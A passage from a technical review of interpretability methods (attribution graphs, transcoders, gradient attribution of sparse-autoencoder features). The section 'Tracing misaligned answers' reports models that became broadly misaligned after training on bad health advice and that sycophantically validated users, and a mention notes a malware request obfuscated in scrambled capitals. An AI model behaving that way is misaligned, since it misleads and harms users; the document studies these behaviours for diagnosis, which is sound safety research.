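In March 2025, Anthropic researchers extended this approach to whole prompts in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substituted these features for the MLPs to form a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

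Half is too few for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and position, and fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values the original model computed. The corrected version then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. As with Steerling's logits, the exact match alone is little evidence that the explanation is correct.

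The attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source node to a feature equals the source's activation times a weight. That weight is the sum over every path between them through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. A feature's value before its threshold is applied equals the sum of its incoming edges, as in the table above.

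To measure influence over several steps, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges, then scale them and add up all paths as CAGE does for sentences. This gives the size of any token's influence on any later feature but not its sign, so a token that suppressed a feature looks the same as one that activated it.

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Graphs for long conversations remain unwieldy, so *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages activations over each turn before training the dictionary. This makes the graph compact, but a node that covers a whole turn cannot show which words in that turn mattered.

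In the main example, an 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. The researchers group them because all three have positive edges to the same later features.

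"National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the heads attend. The graph leaves out this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed. A token can therefore score low in an attribution graph either because it did not matter or because it acted by changing attention. Deleting the word from the prompt would help distinguish the two.

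The worked example shows that predictions can be far off when they treat attention as fixed. The contributions predict that blocking the head from attending to "France" would lower the feature's activation from 2.0 to 0.4. In the real model, the softmax would give the lost weight to other tokens. If all of it went to "The", the activation would be 0.48, close to the prediction. If all of it went to "capital", the activation would rise to 4.4, because the earlier feature would become five times as active.

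The researchers tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of one feature group's activations and measured the effect on later groups. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph. More broadly, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated with the measured effect of ablating it (Spearman correlation of 0.72). Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. The case-study tests also kept attention fixed, so they could confirm paths in the graph but not reveal missing ones.

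Paths traced back from the output end at reconstruction errors, because error nodes have no incoming edges. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to tokens through features, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors. The graph included features for refusing the request, but no paths linked them to the words that activated them.

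A token can also matter by keeping a feature off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, features for familiar names suppress features that lead to a "can't answer" response. A standard attribution graph includes only active features, so it would not show the suppressed ones. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" revealed them.

### Why a head attends where it does

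In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing attention patterns. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on two vectors: the residual stream $h_q$ at the position doing the attending, called the query, and $h_k$ at the position it might attend to, called the key. Writing each as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

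$$h_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{q}\, z_j^{k}\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

The head's matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which features match. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and their match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Against a single competing position with a score of 0, the key gets an attention weight of 0.95, compared with 0.5 without the key feature.

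One also needs to know which heads carried a given edge, but there are too many routes between distant layers to list. With 10 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can pass through one head or none at each, which makes 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

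The method explains a case that the first version could not. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that features at the first "Sally" led to the answer, not why the attention heads attended to that name.

Kamath and colleagues found that the model predicted "Sally" in two steps. At the first "Sally", features for first names matched features for titles at the preceding "Aunt", and attention heads copied over the information that this was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". Both occurrences of "Aunt" therefore helped activate the features that promote "Sally", which attribution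 with fixed attention had not shown.

Knowing which token a feature's input comes from may not explain why the feature is active. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties of things is active only for the yellow question, and a feature for discordant statements is active only for the red one. Both receive strong input from features at "banana", but those inputs do not clearly explain the different results.

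The difference arises because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does so when it does not. Each set's attention depends on how the colour features match the banana features. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A token-to-feature score based on fixed attention would have credited "banana" in both cases and given the colour too little credit.

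These scores explain one position's attention score at a time, but the softmax makes positions compete, so finding out why a head ignored another position still takes manual inspection. Errors also remain an obstacle. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method traced the choice of option to "correct answer" features at "1945", but error nodes obscured how information from the question reached those features.

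### Reading triggers from weights

Since part of each connection is the same for every prompt, researchers can look for the tokens that activate a feature without running any text through the model. The simplest way is to take the dot product of the feature's encoder direction with every token embedding in the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues call the result a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

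De-embedding works less well for features further from the embeddings. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is active on forms of "all", but its top tokens by de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature depends partly on another in layer 18, whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". The connections between features contain similar noise. Two features that are never active together can have a large fixed weight between them, which *Circuit Tracing* calls interference.

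WeightLens, one of two methods from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, tries to separate the real triggers from the noise in three steps:

1. It collects tokens whose de-embedding scores are extreme outliers.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their descriptions.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model alone and keeps those that activate the feature.

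The second step lets the layer-20 feature inherit "all" from the one in layer 18. The third step removes tokens such as "Penh", but it also removes any token that activates the feature only in context. For example, a feature that is active in code for drawing plots has a strong connection to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the plot-drawing feature in isolation, but "receptor" does, so WeightLens finds only a minor part of what the feature responds to.

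WeightLens found validated tokens for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the Gemma and Llama models, features with validated tokens were least common in the middle layers. This fits the idea that middle-layer features depend more on combinations of words, although some may have real trigger tokens whose effect is too indirect for the method to find.

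*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports a related pattern for SAEs. Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder direction with the token embeddings and its decoder direction with the unembedding matrix. They counted a feature as having a clear token meaning if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers had a clear meaning on the input side, but almost none did after the first third of the model. On the output side, the share of features with a clear meaning rose from near zero to over half in the last layer.

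In Gemma 2, both shares were high in the early and late layers and low in the middle ones. The two measurements are nearly the same because Gemma computes logits from its token embeddings and its SAE features have similar encoder and decoder directions. A late Gemma feature that seems to detect a word in the prompt may actually promote that word in the output. The percentages in both models depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative than any single percentage.

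Liu and Deng tested their readings by removing features and measuring the change in the logit of the associated token. The flagged features had larger effects than matched features in 88% to 100% of pairs. As they point out, this test covers only what a feature writes to the residual stream. It cannot show which input tokens activate the feature, so WeightLens's single-token runs are better evidence for triggers.

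Some features have no clear tokens on either side but determine where the next layer attends. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights alone. Removing those that directed a position's attention changed the intended attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features did, depending on the model, layer and head. A feature like this can help determine which tokens activate later features, even though a list of its own top tokens would look like nonsense.

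### Isolating the words behind a context-dependent feature

CircuitLens, the second method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, deals with features whose triggers depend on context. It takes 100 passages that activate a feature and uses the attention-head formula to score how much each earlier token contributed. It masks every token except the activating one and those with unusually large contributions, then groups the passages by which earlier features and heads contributed. A language model describes each group from its unmasked tokens and merges the descriptions into one.

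One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was active on a mix of names and nouns with no obvious theme. The input tokens found to switch it on included earlier mentions of the same thing, and words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature seems to respond to references to something already identified, which a list of the tokens it was active on would not have revealed.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their descriptions with ones based on activations alone. Clarity is high if the feature is more active on new texts that a language model writes from the description than on ordinary text. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on existing texts that fit the description than on other texts. Purity is high if the feature is active mainly on texts that fit. The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, using the stronger of two activation-based baselines.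 The baseline's scores suggest that the two comparisons used partly different features, so scores can only be compared within the same comparison.

| Comparison | Descriptions from | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | Validated tokens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WeightLens | Activations alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| CircuitLens | Isolated tokens, 2.3 billion tokens of text | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
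| CircuitLens | Isolated tokens, 24 million tokens of text | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens | Activations alone, 2.3 billion tokens of text | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

WeightLens descriptions are clearer but less pure, because they list some words that reliably activate the feature and omit the rest of its behaviour. With the same text as the baseline, CircuitLens descriptions were much clearer and slightly better on the other two measures. With about a hundredth of the text, they roughly matched the baseline on clarity but scored much worse on the other two. The smaller run also sampled passages from the whole range of activations instead of only the highest, so the amount of text may not explain the whole drop.

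These scores measure the quality of the final description, so they test the isolated tokens only indirectly. A language model might write a vague description from the correct tokens, or guess the right description from incomplete ones. Deleting the isolated tokens, and separately deleting the same number of other tokens for comparison, would directly test whether the isolated tokens caused the activation.

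### How reliably a trigger works

Even an accurate explanation of why a feature was active in one passage may not hold for similar passages. To measure this for SAEs, Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity (unrelated to gradients here) is the share of the new passages that activate it.

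In an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features scored well. But of 1,347 features with a high interpretability score, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts that fit their labels, and 23 on at most a fifth.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers checked 62 that had failed to activate their feature. People who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of them indistinguishable from real activating passages. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real passages, which suggests that most of the failures were due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

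Larger dictionaries were less reliable, with average sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000. Feature absorption would produce this pattern, because larger dictionaries have more specific features.

The averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often stopped activating when they cut the passage to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. Together these filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. The second filter removes features that depend on distant words, for which the activating token is least informative about what switched the feature on.

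## Which active features affect the output?

A dictionary feature can be strongly active and still have almost no effect on what the model writes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They used a statistical method to rank an SAE's features by how their activations vary with the probability of the correct answer. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

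An active feature may not help explain the output for several reasons. A feature affects the output only if later layers read the direction it adds to the residual stream. In "The capital of France is", a feature active at "The" does not affect the answer if no later head copies it from that position. A feature might also raise the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, which leaves their difference unchanged. Another feature might carry the same information, so that removing either one alone does not change the output. Or the feature might be about equally active on all text, so its activation does not distinguish this prompt from others.

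Ablation measures one feature's effect directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each feature at each position. With 160 features active per token, as in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, a 1,000-token prompt would require 160,000 runs.

### Estimating every ablation at once

A gradient can estimate all of these ablations together. Suppose an ablation replaces feature $j$'s activation $z_j$ with a baseline $\bar z_j$. The decoder is linear, so the residual stream at that position changes from $h$ to $h - (z_j - \bar z_j)\,d_j$. The feature's contribution to the target $f$ is therefore

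$$c_j = f(h) - f\big(h - (z_j - \bar z_j)\, d_j\big).$$

Let $g = \partial f / \partial h$ be the gradient of the target at that position. For a small change $\delta$, $f(h - \delta)$ is approximately $f(h) - g \cdot \delta$, and substituting the change above gives

$$c_j \approx (z_j - \bar z_j)\,(g \cdot d_j).$$

One backward pass gives the gradient $g$ at every position, and one dot product per feature then estimates its effect. This is gradient times input with features in place of embeddings, and researchers often call it attribution patching. The estimate is exact if the target changes linearly between the two activations.

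The table applies it to three invented features.

| Feature | Activation | Gradient along its direction | Estimate with a baseline of zero | Average activation | Estimate with the average as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.05 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

Feature A is the most active but contributes the least, because changes along its direction barely affect the output. Feature C is the least active but strongly lowers the output. The choice of baseline matters most for A, which is nearly always on. A baseline of zero includes A's usual activity in its contribution, while an average baseline includes only the slight amount by which A is more active than usual.

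In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post from OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use the average as the baseline and skip the encoder by replacing $z_j$ with the projection $h \cdot d_j$. The projection can differ from $z_j$ because it also includes interference from other features. In the SAE for three colours, when only red is present, green has an activation of 0 but a projection of −½. This shortcut can therefore give a score to a feature that is not active.

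They also explain why the gradient alone is not enough. It can pick out inactive features that could make a given answer more likely if something activated them. Multiplying the gradient by the activation finds the features that did make the answer more likely. This is the earlier distinction between sensitivity and contribution. For the same reason, they recommend scoring answers the model wrote, rather than ones that a person or another model supplied.

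Direct logit attribution takes less compute because it needs no backward pass. It replaces the gradient with the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome". The score covers only what the feature adds directly to the logits and misses effects that pass through later attention heads or MLPs, so it is more useful near the end of the model than in the middle.

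### Sparse feature circuits

The first-order estimate fails when the target saturates, as gradient times input does for tokens. If the target is $\min(1, z)$, where $z$ is the feature's activation, then at $z = 3$ the estimate is zero, although removing the feature lowers the target from 1 to 0.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reduce this problem with integrated gradients. They compute the gradient at $N = 10$ points between the baseline and the actual activation, then use the average:

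$$c_j \approx (z_j - \bar z_j)\,\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right|_{\bar z_j + \frac{k}{N}(z_j - \bar z_j)}.$$

In the example, four of the ten points (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) lie on the slope, which gives an estimate of 1.2 for a true effect of 1. The same ten passes can be used for all features at one place in the model. Features in different layers need separate passes, because changing the earlier features also changes the later ones, so the number of passes grows with both $N$ and the depth of the model.

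Marks and colleagues tested both estimates on Pythia 70M, with SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. The baseline for each feature was its activation on a matching prompt with the other grammatical number, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher". On 30 prompts, they compared the estimates with the effects of actually replacing single features and reconstruction errors. The first-order estimate was generally accurate but sometimes too small, especially in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients gave considerably better estimates there. They present these comparisons as scatter plots, so there is no single accuracy figure.

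They then kept only the features and errors with large estimated effects, along with the connections between them, and called the result a sparse feature circuit. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They did this only from the third layer onwards, because features in earlier layers often respond to specific words that the test sentences might not contain. Averaged over four sentence types, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. But for sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, a circuit of 86 nodes preserved only 21%.

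Some nodes in these circuits are reconstruction errors, which nobody can label. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance. Error nodes also make the comparison with neurons uneven, because one error node can hold far more information than one neuron.

A more practical test used a classifier that predicted whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. Marks and colleagues found the features that most affected the classifier, read through them and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy at predicting gender from the classifier's output fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance. The estimates were evidently accurate enough to identify features the classifier relied on, and the labels were accurate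 enough for a person to sort them.

Estimating the effect of one feature at a time still misses redundancy, as leave-one-out does for words. *Matryoshka attribution* avoids this by testing components in groups to learn a ranking. Each training step keeps roughly the top $k$ components, for a random $k$, replaces the others with their values on a second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original output. After a single step, the scores would be a form of integrated gradients. With full training, the method led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. That score is for connections between attention heads and MLP layers, although the method also works on SAE features. The method needs thousands of training steps. It also produces one ranking for a whole task, so it does not explain a single answer.

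### Input features and output features

Some features mainly detect patterns in the prompt and others mainly promote words in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and output features, and give each feature a score for both roles. Both scores start from the 20 vocabulary tokens whose logits the feature's decoder direction raises most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues strongly amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the token on the list that the model now ranks highest, and compute

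$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with amplification minus $P$ without it.

One study computed input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

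Two features illustrate the difference. A feature in layer 8 has "primary" and its variants at the top of its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just occurred. A feature in layer 22 has forms of "hair" in its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

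Low output scores also explain part of the poor result for SAEs on AxBench, the steering benchmark on which simpler methods did better. Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores improved SAE steering two- to threefold. Part of that gain comes from comparing against the original benchmark's lower SAE scores, which were 0.191 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 0.140 at another. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at the first layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the second. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

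The output score measures whether a feature can promote its own list of words when amplified on an unrelated prompt, so a feature with a low score may still have mattered to a particular answer. A "France" feature in an early layer would score low even if the answer "Paris" depended on it, because its effect would pass through later features. Finding out what a feature did in one prompt still requires the gradient or an ablation on that prompt.

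Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested how much it helps to rank features by gradient as well as activation. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies the two, averages the result over the prompt's tokens and keeps only features with a positive score. They gave Gemma 2 9B questions about short passages, using only questions it had answered correctly. They then removed the features ranked highest by GradSAE or by average activation alone. The table shows how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

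| Features removed | Highest average activation | Highest GradSAE score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Removing the ten most active features barely affected the answers, while removing the ten with the highest GradSAE scores spoiled nearly half of them. Removing the lowest-ranked features under either ranking had almost no effect. This is direct evidence that activation alone is a poor guide to which features affect the output. GradSAE does have the advantage of using the answer, since its gradient starts from the answer's logits.

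Shu and colleagues also replaced the top features for one question with those for another question about the same passage. The model then gave the second question's answer at most 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they chose features by activation. A set of features can evidently be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce it.

### Tracing misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to look for the causes of bad behaviour in two models. OpenAI had trained the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had then become misaligned in unrelated ways too. The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers from this model, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For every feature, they computed the attribution for each answer, averaged it over the prompt's tokens, and subtracted the aligned answer's average from the misaligned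 answer's. They then averaged this difference over the pairs and took the top 100 features.

The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers because the prompt comes before either one. The score is therefore equivalent to attributing the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. A feature that raises both log-probabilities equally has a score of zero.

For comparison, the researchers also took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They tested both sets by suppressing each feature in the misaligned model, amplifying it in the aligned one, and having GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of the features chosen by attribution than of those chosen by activation difference could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

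The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of answers, attribution again found more features that could steer the behaviour, with larger average effects. The attribution method compares answers from a single model, while the other method compares two models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from attribution itself. Needing only one model is an advantage, since a suitable aligned model may not exist.

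The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it also increased the bad behaviour more than steering with any other feature in either set: misalignment increased by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is most active on heated political writing, and its direction promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

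Surprisingly, one feature can increase two different kinds of bad behaviour, but this effect may be less specific than it sounds. Amplifying the feature made the models write aggressive and extreme text, which a grader would probably count as misaligned whatever had caused the original behaviour. The steering tests show that the feature can produce these behaviours, but the evidence that it did so in the original answers is the attribution score, a first-order estimate.

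### Predicting an error and causing it

Many researchers find features by looking for activations that predict a behaviour. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested whether features that predict wrong answers also cause them. They used Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets. Many of the predictive features responded to the wording of the prompt, the topic or the letter of the correct option, so the researchers filtered out the worst of these. They then used direct logit attribution to choose 77 features to intervene on.

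Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that changing the features that were active in the question or the answer options shifted the balance between the correct answer and its closest rival more than changing random active features did, but rarely changed the model's answer. A feature that favoured the correct answer under one prompt format or order of options could also disfavour it under another. They conclude that the features reflect competition between the options rather than a mechanism that produces errors.

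Guo and colleagues explain mathematically why a feature can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose two features are always equally active and only the second affects the output. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, even though removing that feature does nothing. Adding more ordinary prompts doesn't correct this mistake, because the two features are equally active in all of them. A gradient can reveal it because it depends on how the model would respond to a change that no prompt produced.

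They measured the gap on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each model. For each feature, they fitted a probe, in this case a linear regression that predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from activations along the feature's direction at the final token. They then removed features one at a time and compared the change in log-probability with the changes predicted by the probe and by the gradient.

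| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are worse than a coin flip mainly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts no change for any feature that is active only at earlier ones. Probes that read an average over all positions almost never predict no change, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe.

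The gradient was less accurate on the two Gemma models, where its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured changes, compared with 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama. It also becomes less accurate as the change to a feature gets larger. When Guo and colleagues shifted each feature in their statistical ranking by an amount equal to its highest activation, the estimate was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the features. At five times that amount, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. The gradient is therefore reliable for predicting the effect of removing one feature, but much less so for strong steering.

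### Do attribution scores match measured effects?

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), a second study from October 2026, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran GPT-2 Small on film reviews and trained two probes to predict a review's sentiment from the SAE features at its last token. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 features. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input then scored the features by their influence on the probe. To measure the features' actual effects on the model's output, they changed the features inside GPT-2 and recorded the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

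On the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not significant. All three methods explained the same probe, so their agreement was not evidence that they had found the features that affect GPT-2's output.

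Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 reviews so that they knew which word had changed the sentiment. They added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to some reviews and deleted the only emotional word from others. They then checked whether features whose activations had changed got higher scores than random ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so random ranking would give 0.5. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many features.

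Another possible explanation is that, in this test, an added clause always comes at the end, next to the token where the features are read, while a deleted word could be anywhere. The figure for insertions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 other reviews, which contain no information about the edited one, did exactly as well as scores for the edited review itself. The test seems to show that insertions change features that generally have high scores, not that SHAP detected the inserted text.

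The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Xie and Al-Moubayed | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The scores explain | A probe's sentiment prediction | The model's own log-probability of the answer |
| The interventions measure | GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" | The same log-probability |
| Scores in the main test | Averages over 2,000 reviews | One for each prompt |
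| Main intervention | Adding to a feature at the last token | Removing a feature from every position but the first |

The first two rows suggest a reason: Xie and Al-Moubayed explained a probe's output but measured effects on GPT-2's. A feature can help a probe recognise sentiment without GPT-2 using it to choose between the two words. Guo and colleagues' results support this explanation. They also tested GPT-2, at a nearby layer, and the gradient of the model's own output predicted 92% of the signs correctly, so the model and layer are unlikely to be the problem. When they kept the same ablations but used a probe to predict the effects, accuracy fell sharply.

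But the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear probe's raw weights also explain the probe, and they did predict the direction of the effects. Their correlation with the effects was 0.41, whereas SHAP scores for the same probe had a correlation of −0.05. The probe and GPT-2 must have had something in common for the weights to predict the effects.

The averaging explains why SHAP did worse. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and a baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the average activation over 100 reviews as the baseline, then averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews from the same dataset. The average difference should be close to zero, so the sign of the final score depends mostly on which 100 reviews they happened to draw. Their intervention also added a fixed amount to each feature, which tests sensitivity,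 as the weights do, rather than the contribution SHAP is meant to measure.

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores for individual reviews, which avoid the averaging problem, with the effects of removing features. Among features active in the review, the average correlation between the score and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are weak, even though this comparison is much closer to the one by Guo and colleagues. The most likely reason is the mismatch between the probe and the model, although the ablations also changed every token while the scores covered only the last one.

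Neither study separates these explanations completely. A direct test would repeat the ablations on the same film reviews but take the gradient of GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". If the scores then predicted the effects as well as they did for Guo and colleagues, the probe would have been the main problem.

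## Do high-attribution tokens match the features that matter?

Input attributions and dictionary features can seem to disagree even when both describe a model correctly. The effects of tokens through features can be arranged in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. A token's score is its row total, and a feature's score is its column total. The highest-scoring token may therefore have little effect through the highest-scoring feature. Few researchers have measured how often this happens.

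### One table, two sets of totals

The chain rule, which ties tokens to features and features to the output, gives this table exactly for gradient times input. Taking the dot product of each side with token *i*'s embedding gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i = \sum_{t,j} s_{t,j}\, c_{i,t,j} + r_i, \qquad s_{t,j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_t} \cdot d_j, \qquad c_{i,t,j} = \frac{\partial z_{t,j}}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i.$$

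Here $s_{t,j}$ is the effect on the target of one more unit of feature *j* at position *t*, and $c_{i,t,j}$ is token *i*'s contribution to that feature's activation. The last term, $r_i$, is the part of the score that passes through the reconstruction error.

Suppose a film review contains the words "not good", and the target is the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative". A "positive word" feature raises the target by 1 per unit of activation, and a "negated praise" feature lowers it by 1. "Good" adds 2 to the activation of both features, and "not" adds 1 to the activation of "negated praise". There is no reconstruction error.

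| | Through "positive word" | Through "negated praise" | Token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature's contribution | +2 | −3 | −1 |

"Good" scores 0, although it supplies all of one feature's activation and two thirds of the other's. A reader who saw only the token scores would conclude that the model had ignored the word.

Whether the zero is a mistake depends on how the features respond to larger changes. If they just added up their inputs, removing "good" would remove both +2 and −2, and the target would stay at −1. But a feature for negated praise should need both words. Suppose it is inactive below a threshold of 2.5 and takes its full value above it, as features do in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2. Neither word reaches the threshold alone. The target is then −1 for "not good", +2 for "good" and 0 for "not", so removing "good" raises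 the target by 1 and removing "not" raises it by 3. The gradient doesn't capture the effect of removing "good" because a small change leaves the feature active.

A norm of the gradient would highlight "good". If its embedding is (2, 2) and the two features read its first and second entries, the gradient is (1, −1). The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is 0, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values is 2. However, the norm does not show that the two features' effects have opposite signs.

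### When the equation holds

Every path from the prompt to the output must pass through the activations the dictionary decomposes. A dictionary for the residual stream at all positions meets this condition. A dictionary for a single MLP's output doesn't, because information also flows around that MLP. Applying a dictionary only at the last token also fails, because attention heads in later layers can move information from earlier positions. Paths that bypass the dictionary need a separate term.

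The slopes describe only small changes. An inactive feature has a slope of zero, so a token that keeps a feature inactive gets no attribution for that effect.

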